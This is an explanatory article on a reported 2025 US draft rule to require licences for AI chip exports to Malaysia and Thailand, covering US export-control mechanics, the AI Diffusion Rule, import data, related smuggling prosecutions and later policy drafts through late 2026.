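# The Reported 2025 US Draft Rule on AI Chip Exports to Malaysia and Thailand

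## US controls on AI chips before July 2025

In the summer of 2025, the US Commerce Department was drafting a rule to restrict shipments of advanced AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand, so that China could not obtain the chips through intermediaries there. The department did not publish the draft, but Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) revealed it on 4 July. No rule limited to the two countries followed. A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has required licences for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil since 19 November 2026.

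Data centres use thousands of AI chips to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia is the best-known designer of these chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. It had already expanded its controls several times before the draft rule, which would have extended them further.

### How a US export licence works

The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. Most goods leave the United States without a licence. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item, destination, end user and end use.

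An exporter looks up the item on a control list. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers containing them, such as servers, fall under 4A090. BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups, including Group A for closer partners and Group D for countries of concern. Each of these two groups is divided into numbered lists. In Group D, D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be on several lists at once.

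A buyer can trigger a licence requirement even in a country that is on none of these lists, for instance because BIS has put the company on its Entity List of restricted parties or because its parent company is Chinese. The intended use can also trigger one, such as building a supercomputer in China. These requirements often depend on what the exporter knows, and "knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS therefore publishes "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must look into before shipping.

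The EAR still apply after a chip leaves the United States. They cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. A Malaysian firm that sends an Nvidia server on to China therefore needs a US licence, even though no American takes part in the sale. Without this rule, a buyer in China could avoid the controls by buying through a middleman in a third country.

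Nvidia's processors are mostly made in Taiwan and may never cross a US border, so BIS controls them through its foreign direct product rule. The text, reproduced by the online archive AGORA in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), brings a foreign-made chip under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The chip must also be going to a destination, or serving a use, that the rule covers. Advanced chipmaking depends heavily on American tools and design software, so few advanced chips fall outside the rule.

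As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could generally still rent access to one in a data centre abroad.

An exporter who needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews applications together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. BIS may grant the licence, attach conditions to it, give notice that it intends to deny it, or return the application without action. Licence exceptions allow shipments that meet stated conditions to go ahead without a licence. Each licence requirement has a review policy, which may be a presumption of approval unless there is a problem, a presumption of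 denial, or case-by-case review, which falls between the two. Depending on the policy, a licence requirement can amount to a near-ban or to little more than paperwork and delay. Outsiders have trouble telling which it is. When commenters asked for licensing statistics, BIS answered in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a statute generally obliges it to withhold certain licensing information.

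### Total processing performance

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Neural networks consist largely of this arithmetic. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers. The calculation adds up all the processing units on the chip. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the calculation uses the highest result.

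Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which Nvidia advertises as 312 trillion operations. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, but the bit length is half as great, so the TPP is the same and a designer cannot lower it by quoting the chip's speed on longer numbers.

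Since October 2023 the upper class of controlled chips, 3A090.a, has covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. The density test stops buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones that together are just as powerful. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04, so it meets both tests. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the 2023 rule, notes that the density threshold is close to the A100's figure. A lower class, 3A090.b, covers chips that fall somewhat short of these thresholds.

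### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They required a licence to send certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. They also restricted items bound for Chinese supercomputers. BIS argued that such computing power would help China modernise its military, design weapons and run large-scale surveillance.

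The 2022 thresholds covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, so a chip could avoid the controls by staying within either limit. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, Nvidia made versions of its chips for the Chinese market with the interconnect slowed to below the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. One of these, the A800, had an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second and kept considerable capability. In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, added the density test and brought the modified chips under control.

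Another weakness of the 2022 rule was that it mainly targeted buyers inside China, so Chinese firms could look to subsidiaries or partners elsewhere. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the partner groups A:5 or A:6. By CSIS's count, this added 43 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS wanted to prevent diversion, in which chips reach a buyer who could not lawfully have received them directly. It adopted a presumption of approval for most of the added countries but kept a presumption of denial for the arms-embargoed group and Macau.

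The same rule required a licence for any buyer that was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the buyer was located. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore needed a licence from late 2023.

Other buyers in Malaysia and Thailand did not need a licence. Neither country was a target in 2022 or belonged to the country groups that BIS added in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) therefore counts both among the five countries that the November 2026 rule made subject to a licence requirement, in addition to those in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. In 2024 an exporter could send servers containing A100s to a Malaysian-owned data centre without applying to BIS, as long as it did not know of a prohibited user or use. Sending those servers on to China without a licence was already illegal. But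 BIS received no application to review before the first shipment, so a dishonest buyer only had to convince the seller.

Smuggling continued after the 2023 changes. CSIS cites investigative reports of bulk orders worth more than $100 million, some for entire servers. In 2024 BIS added eight red flags to its guidance, which put more of the burden of detection on exporters.

BIS issued its main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as interim final rules, which take effect before the public has finished commenting. One reason was to keep buyers from stockpiling chips before the controls applied, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. The AI Diffusion Rule was also an interim final rule, but BIS gave companies four months to comply.

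### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration extended chip controls to one group of countries at a time until its last week in office, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send chips in the 3A090.a class, or servers containing them, anywhere in the world. It also introduced the first controls on the model weights, the numerical parameters that result from training, of the most advanced closed AI models. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries. Smugglers can get around a list of controlled countries by moving to one that is not on it. A worldwide requirement removes that option and lets the government see where the chips go, but it also brings honest buyers everywhere under the licensing system.

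BIS eased that burden unevenly. Analysts, including those at CSIS in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, describe the result as three tiers:

- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany. Companies with headquarters there could generally receive chips in those places under a licence exception, after certifying that they would follow certain conditions.
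- The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, where the presumption of denial remained.
- Everyone else was in the middle tier. Malaysia and Thailand were here, since neither appeared on the list of partners.

BIS would presume approval of exports to a middle-tier country up to a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and refuse applications beyond it. That is about 158,000 A100s, or some 50,000 of Nvidia's newer H100s, which have a TPP of roughly 15,800 each. A government could as much as double its allocation by giving assurances to Washington. A separate exception would let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, around 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Data-centre operators that accepted security requirements could apply to become "validated end users" and obtain far more.

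Malaysia and Thailand thus went from no general licence requirement to a cap on large purchases. The terms were still much milder than those for China, and BIS argued that they allowed any AI development short of the frontier. But the cap applied to each country as a whole, so an honest buyer could be refused because others had used up the country's allocation.

Allies and technology companies objected to the rule, according to Malay Mail's (2025) account of the Bloomberg report. Many allies were not on the list of partners, which included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, Portugal, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were all in the middle tier. BIS, under new leadership, later agreed, writing that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

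### The May 2025 announcement

That criticism comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), a press release issued on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS said it planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and would issue a replacement rule later.

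Despite its title, the press release did not repeal the Diffusion Rule. The rule had formally taken effect on 13 January 2025, and its amendments were already part of the EAR. To remove them, BIS had to publish another rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Until it did, the text of the EAR stayed the same, and companies had the announcement as a guide to how officials meant to use their discretion. *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published at the time by the law firm Reed Smith, likewise describes an "intent to rescind", with a formal notice to follow.

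The notice took a long time to appear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed the rescission as a separate rulemaking in the 2025 federal regulatory agenda. A copy of the regulations that the website CustomsMobile last checked on 26 August 2026 still contained instructions for licence applicants about "a per-country TPP allocation", which was part of the Diffusion Rule. The worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations, unenforced, until the November 2026 rule removed it.

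In the meantime, it was unclear exactly what the law required. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, urged BIS to clarify that a separate January 2025 rule, on the checks chip factories must make on their customers, was still in effect. When BIS wrote the worldwide requirement for 3A090.a chips, it also replaced the 2023 requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, since the new one covered those countries too. Read literally, the promise not to enforce the new requirement therefore left BIS with no requirement to enforce on shipments of the strongest chips to Saudi Arabia, or even to China. BIS clearly did not intend that, and Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule as restoring the earlier requirements.

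When Bloomberg reported the draft rule on 4 July 2025, US regulations required a licence to export a 3A090.a chip to Malaysia or Thailand. However, BIS had told its officials to ignore that requirement, so an exporter could ship to an ordinary customer in either country without a licence.

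## What the July 2025 draft was reported to say

All public knowledge of the draft comes from one news story. Bloomberg Law published it on 4 July 2025 and attributed its account to "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because they were discussing private conversations. They said the rule was not final and could still change. Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* reprinted the story at length, while most other outlets summarised it. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment and has not published the draft, so the public cannot check the story against the text.

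### Licences for Malaysia and Thailand

The draft's main provision would have required a licence to export AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. Companies that could ship to ordinary customers there without a licence would have had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and wait for a decision. Officials could then have questioned suspicious orders, such as a thousand servers for a new company with no data centre. They would also have had a record of where the chips were supposed to be. Sales to Chinese-owned buyers in both countries had required a licence since 2023, so the change would mainly have affected sales to other buyers.

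Bloomberg did not report how BIS would have reviewed the applications, so the draft could have meant anything from a near-ban to the presumption of approval that BIS had adopted for most of the countries it added in 2023. Bloomberg also did not report which classes of chip the draft covered, or whether small orders were exempt.

### Repeal of the Diffusion Rule

Officials planned to issue the new requirement together with a formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing system that BIS had stopped enforcing in May. Buyers in Poland or India would have seen no change in practice, while those in Malaysia or Thailand would have gone from an unenforced licence requirement to an enforced one. Repeal would also have removed the national caps on computing power, and Bloomberg's sources mentioned no new ones.

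The draft would have kept the 2022 restrictions on China and the 2023 restrictions on more than 40 other countries. Because the Diffusion Rule had overwritten the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips, BIS would have had to restore that requirement as well as add Malaysia and Thailand.

### The grace period and the supply-chain exemptions

Two provisions would have softened the change for companies with large operations in the region. The first was a grace period of a few months after publication, during which firms headquartered in the United States or "a few dozen friendly nations" could have kept shipping AI chips to both countries without a licence. An American cloud company fitting out a data centre in Malaysia, for example, could have taken delivery of servers already on order while it prepared its licence applications. Once the grace period ended, it would have needed licences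 unless another exemption applied.

A grace period also gives buyers time to stockpile, which BIS had tried to prevent in 2022 and 2023. Restricting the grace period to firms from friendly countries would have reduced that risk, but perhaps not by much. Bloomberg described the condition as applying to the firm that ships the chips. If the draft was written the same way, an American server maker could have kept delivering to any ordinary Malaysian customer during the grace period.

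The other provision was a set of exemptions to prevent supply-chain disruptions. Many semiconductor companies use plants in Southeast Asia for packaging, the step in which a chip is encased for mounting in a device. A chip may enter Malaysia for this work and leave without any Malaysian customer using it. Without an exemption, its owner might have needed a licence to have it packaged there. Bloomberg's sources did not say which shipments would qualify or what records a plant would have to keep.

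### What the draft left out

According to Bloomberg's sources, the draft was far from a full replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Above all, it did not settle what security conditions should apply to US chips in overseas data centres. Such conditions can govern who may enter a site, who may rent its computers and what other equipment may be installed there. They mattered most for the Middle East, where the US was negotiating very large sales. A 27 June letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentions a reported limit of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the United Arab Emirates alone.

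The committee wanted strict security standards at overseas data centres and a ban on physical or remote access by Chinese entities. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked for "robust security guardrails" in the replacement rule. Bloomberg reported that US officials worried about Chinese companies using overseas data centres remotely, but it described no provision addressing this. A Malaysian data centre might therefore have obtained chips under a licence and rented them to a Chinese company, unless BIS had prohibited this in the licence conditions.

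A month earlier, Lutnick had described the replacement rather differently to Congress. On 4 June he told a Senate appropriations panel that allies could buy AI chips on two conditions, according to Axios' *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025). An "approved American data center operator" had to run the chips, and an approved American operator also had to run the cloud service using the data centre. Lutnick did not explain how a company would gain approval.

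Lutnick's test depended on who ran the chips, while the reported draft depended on where they went, so the two could give opposite results. A data centre that Oracle ran in Malaysia might have passed Lutnick's test automatically, but under the draft it would have needed licences once the grace period ended. One run by a Malaysian company would have failed his test, but could have applied for a licence under the draft. The story does not indicate that officials had added his conditions to the draft. Some in Congress still expected them. In a letter of 17 July, Alford (2025), a Republican congressman from Missouri, told Lutnick that his testimony had included "key elements" of a new framework.

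Bloomberg also left open whether the administration would later extend licensing to more countries.

### Errors in later coverage

Several summaries of the draft are unreliable. The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* describes the grace period as permission to supply the United States and friendly nations, but it concerned shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. An investor note, UBS's *Who could win and lose on tighter Trump AI controls*, presents the same provision as a lasting concession that would let American data-centre operators keep importing chips. It also refers to an "AI Diffusion Act", though the Diffusion Rule was a regulation and Congress passed no such act. The Nation Thailand's *US plans to restrict AI chip exports to Thailand and Malaysia* (2025) attributes the concerns about the two countries to the Biden administration,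 which had left office in January, and misidentifies Lutnick as the Treasury secretary.

The restrictions were only a draft, though Kaohoon International's headline, *Washington Tightens Nvidia Shipment to Malaysia and Thailand to Curb China Access*, suggests that they were already in force. The draft would require licences that BIS could grant, so it was not a ban. Nor was it a "proposed rule", which in US law is a text that an agency publishes for public comment before it decides.

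### The surge in shipments to Malaysia

Bloomberg pointed to trade data showing a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese government data from a post on X. In April 2025 Malaysia imported more than $2.74 billion of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. It imported $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, drawing on the same post, puts January imports at $1.12 billion, eight times the total a year earlier.

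These numbers are imprecise. Taiwan's trade administration publishes totals for broad customs headings, and the one for computers covers both cheap laptops and Nvidia's most expensive servers. Another heading combines AI accelerators with other computer parts. Published figures also conflict. For Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, TrendForce gives $2.40 billion. APH Networks' *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, which reposts an article from Tom's Hardware, gives $1.87 billion once an obvious slip of "billion" for "million" is corrected. For March 2024, they give $161 million and $402 million respectively. Both sources still show a steep rise, and laptops are unlikely to account for much of it.

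A larger difficulty is that import data show only that goods arrived, not whether they stayed. To measure diversion, an investigator would have to compare imports with the chips actually running in Malaysian data centres, or trace individual servers to China. Malaysia's export statistics would help only if smugglers declared their cargo honestly. Nvidia's accounts are little help either, because the company reports revenue by the customer's billing location, which can differ from where the chips are delivered. Singapore's government told parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The other sales billed to Singapore involved no shipments into the country.

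The timing fits more than one explanation. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia began rising in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls on China, as one would expect if Chinese buyers had turned to middlemen. But Malaysia was also building data centres for companies such as Oracle. Buyers had another reason to hurry in the spring of 2025 because the Diffusion Rule, as the APH Networks repost mentions, was due to apply from 15 May. Anyone who expected a cap on Malaysian purchases would have wanted delivery in April, the record month.

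There was much less public evidence for including Thailand than for including Malaysia. Bloomberg cited no shipment figures or prosecution involving Thailand, and UBS called Nvidia's exposure there "less clear".

### The Singapore fraud case

A prosecution in Singapore offered more specific evidence. On 27 February 2025 prosecutors charged Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming with fraud over purchases of servers, accusing them of deceiving two American suppliers, Dell and Super Micro, about where the servers would end up. (Bloomberg's story mistakenly says they defrauded customers.) Prosecutors said the case involved $390 million of transactions (The Star, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). Early investigations indicated that the servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, and may have contained Nvidia chips (Chua, *Nvidia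 chips case*, 2026).

The charges are for fraud because Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the defendants lied to the suppliers, but not that any chip reached China. A week before Bloomberg's story appeared, prosecutors asked for another eight weeks, and Malay Mail described the investigation as still in its early stages.

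It has grown a good deal since. By April 2026 the police had looked into 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), and prosecutors had charged Jenny Lim, the finance chief of Wei's company, Aperia International. Further charges followed in July. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out the allegations:

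- Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers, when this was false.
- Li told Super Micro in November 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out. He also passed himself off as its employee, although he controlled it.
- Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million.

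Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offences of consenting to money laundering by two companies in which Shi was a key officer, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Those companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International. The case now involves five people and six companies. Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges against them, according to a July statement by their lawyers quoted in *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026).

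If the allegations are true, a supplier's own checks can fail on a large scale, which is an argument for having BIS review sales. But the reported draft would have covered only part of this scheme. The suppliers believed they were selling to an end user in Singapore, which the draft did not cover, so they would still have shipped without a licence. The new requirement would have applied to the re-export from Singapore to Malaysia, and it would have relied on the people who had allegedly lied to Dell to apply to BIS for a licence. The draft would still have helped US prosecutors, who could have treated the unlicensed shipment to Malaysia as an offence without tracing the servers any further.

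Malaysian police also opened an inquiry in April 2025 into whether the country was a transit hub or local companies were acting as fronts, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

### Nvidia's position and the cost of licensing

Nvidia declined to comment on the draft, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already rejected its premise. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that he told Bloomberg in Taipei on 17 May, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Huang argued that Nvidia's latest system, Grace Blackwell, weighs nearly two tons and so could not be smuggled in a backpack, and that customers who wanted to keep buying from Nvidia had every reason to police themselves.

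Neither reason rules out the kind of scheme alleged in Singapore. Heavy equipment travels as freight, and the alleged fraud depended on false statements about the end user, not on hiding the goods. The purchases also began in 2023, before Grace Blackwell was on sale. Self-policing works only with customers who mean to obey the rules. Singapore had charged the three men almost three months before Huang spoke, so "no evidence" was too strong, although a charge is not proof. A 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee contrasted his statement with smuggling cases that US prosecutors had since brought.

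Huang's view of the commercial stakes was better supported. According to TrendForce, Malaysia imported $5.33 billion of GPUs from February to April 2025, equal to about 12% of the $43 billion in revenue that Nvidia had forecast for the quarter. Much of this trade may have been legitimate. Oracle was expanding in Malaysia, and Kaohoon International notes that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had announced investments in Thailand. A licence requirement would have slowed these projects along with any smuggling. UBS expected operators that were building without firm customers, or hoping for Chinese ones, to lose the most, and thought they might cancel orders.

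Huang called limits on American technology abroad "precisely wrong", and the administration shared part of his reasoning. US officials wanted other countries to build their AI systems on American chips before China could offer a good alternative. A Malaysian company that had to wait months for a licence would have had more reason to consider a Chinese alternative.

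## From July 2025 to October 2026: why no rule appeared

Ten days after Bloomberg reported the draft, Malaysia introduced its own control on AI chips. The US Commerce Department published no rule for Malaysia or Thailand until November 2026, and officials have given no public reason for the delay.

### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry imposed an immediate permit requirement on high-performance AI chips of US origin. It applies to exports, transit and transhipment, in which cargo changes ships or planes in Malaysia. The ministry's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) bases the requirement on Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision that covers goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping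 such goods if they know, or have "reasonable grounds" to suspect, that the goods will be misused or used for a restricted activity.

The announcement first requires a permit for "all exports", but then describes a duty that falls only on traders who know or suspect that something is wrong. If the narrower version is correct, an exporter with no suspicions need not notify anyone, and a smuggler could falsely claim to have had none. The words "reasonable grounds" make that claim harder to defend if, for instance, a buyer has asked for expensive servers in unmarked boxes. The ministry presented the measure as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list of strategic items. The catch-all test would no longer apply to the chips once they were listed.

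The rule does not cover imports, so a data centre in Malaysia could still receive Nvidia servers without a Malaysian permit. The ministry did not explain this choice, but Malaysia had good reason to make it. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and those data centres need chips. In addition, Washington's complaint was about chips being re-exported from Malaysia.

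The US draft would have placed the check earlier, before the chips reached Malaysia. The Malaysian rule gave local officials legal authority over shipments that the United States could otherwise pursue only from abroad, but the officials still had to find those shipments. Like the US draft as reported, the Malaysian rule did not address the rental of chips that stayed in Malaysia.

### Thailand's response

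Thailand's government did not respond to requests for comment on the draft. w.media's *Malaysia, Thailand targeted for AI chip curbs over China concerns* reports that when Bloomberg had asked earlier about possible curbs on smuggling, the government said it was awaiting details. No Thai counterpart to the Malaysian permit rule is known.

Thai businesses were more forthcoming. Technology and data-centre executives told the Bangkok Post that the restrictions could disrupt the country's investment in cloud computing (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025, *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*). Kriangkrai Thiennukul, chairman of the Federation of Thai Industries, saw the plan as part of a trade war that began in Donald Trump's first term (The Nation Thailand, 2025, *US blocks AI chip access to China, warning sign for Thailand, Malaysia*).

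### Trade talks and sales to China

Thailand's more immediate problem with Washington was the 36% tariff on Thai goods that Trump announced on 8 July 2025, to start in August. The Federation of Thai Industries estimated that the tariff could cut exports by $24.5 billion to $27.6 billion, DIGITIMES reported. Malaysia was negotiating too, and in October 2025 it signed a trade agreement with the United States that included terms on export controls.

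US officials may have held the draft back as leverage in these talks, or dropped it in return for Malaysian cooperation, but no official has confirmed either account. The dates are consistent with both, and also with a draft that stalled for an unrelated reason.

US policy towards China was also changing. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let China buy Nvidia's second most advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain advanced chips going to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. In March 2026 national security requirements were still holding up the shipments, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters.

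One argument for the draft was that chips sent to Malaysia might end up in China. The change weakened that argument for the H200, which BIS may license for sale to China directly. The argument still held for Nvidia's most advanced chips, and for buyers in China that BIS would refuse. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, found "mixed signals" about what Washington wanted to achieve. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, it argued that the H200 sales would help Chinese AI companies in the short term without slowing China's efforts to replace American chips.

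Diplomacy with Beijing may also have discouraged new restrictions, since a rule on Malaysia and Thailand would in effect have targeted China. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026 while Democrats in Congress were pressing him over his dealings with China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The link to the draft rule is again an inference, as nobody with knowledge of the draft has publicly said that the talks stopped it.

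### The worldwide draft of March 2026

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a much broader draft, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". On 26 February it appeared on the website of the White House office that reviews regulations. The draft would have required US permission for "virtually all exports of AI accelerators", according to Bloomberg, so it would have covered close allies as well as Malaysia and Thailand.

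Alper and Nellis described a document that set conditions according to the number of chips:

- Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could still need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the recipient would have to use software that prevented them from being linked into a larger cluster.
- Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government to the US government. Saudi Arabia had already had to give such assurances.
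- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits by US export-control officials.
- For 200,000 chips or more, the foreign country might have to invest in AI data centres in the United States or give security guarantees.

BIS would have reviewed applications case by case. It would have considered agreements between governments and how much computing power each end user wanted, according to Eastland (2026) in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*.

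The two-country draft targeted places where officials suspected diversion and did not affect buyers in Germany or India. The worldwide draft instead based its requirements on the size of the purchase and what the buyer's government would offer in return. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the worldwide draft could help address diversion. But he considered its licence requirements "overly broad" and saw a risk that officials would use them to bargain with allies rather than for security.

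The Commerce Department said it would not return to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". In some respects, though, the new draft was stricter, since even small orders and orders from close allies could have needed a licence. It was more generous to very large projects. An order of 200,000 H100s comes to about 3.2 billion TPP, four times what the Diffusion Rule allotted to an ordinary middle-tier country for three years, but the reports on the new draft mention no national cap.

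The department said on 5 March that it was discussing how to formalise the approach behind its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States. Eight days later it withdrew the draft. Bloomberg reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) that the withdrawal notice gave no details. A US official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft" and that the reported discussions had been preliminary.

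A former official told Freifeld, who covered the withdrawal of the March draft for Reuters, that it likely reflected disagreement within the administration over how to achieve AI supremacy while addressing national security concerns. This is the closest thing to a reported cause, but it is one outsider's judgement and concerns only the March draft. The same disagreement could have held up the July draft eight months earlier. Officials may also have set the July draft aside because they were planning the larger one, since a worldwide licence requirement would have made a separate rule for two countries unnecessary. No direct evidence supports either possibility.

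### The Remote Access Security Act

While the administration was debating where chips could be exported, Congress was turning its attention to who could rent remote access to them. Export controls still generally did not cover this access, which the Institute for Security and Technology called "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around limits on physical exports.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power to license remote access as it licenses exports, re-exports and transfers. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill in December, and the House passed Lawler's bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

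Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains how the House bill would work. The bill covers foreign persons who use a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten US national security or foreign policy. The item can be outside the United States if it is subject to US export jurisdiction, so an Nvidia server in Malaysia could qualify. But the bill would not itself prohibit any rental. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items, users and uses needed a licence.

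Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the companion bill, argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for such remote access under existing law. If he was right, BIS could have controlled the delivery of chips to Malaysia but could not, on its own, have stopped companies from renting those chips to Chinese customers. BIS still adopted a remote-access control in November 2026.

On 20 March 2026 the bill was awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee, and no later progress has been reported. Lawmakers still described the gap as open in June, when Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. Gottheimer complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Their more modest bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce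 Department.

### The Megaspeed investigations

Smuggling remained a concern, and the most prominent investigation involved Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with a Malaysian subsidiary called SpeedMatrix. Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). US authorities suspect that it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies this and says it complies with US export controls and has cooperated with US authorities. It has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips.

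The US inquiry predates the July 2025 draft. The Commerce Department said in a joint statement with the Justice Department (2026) that it began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. On 24 June, ten days before Bloomberg's story, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore. Officials may have had the case in mind when they drafted the rule, but they have not said so.

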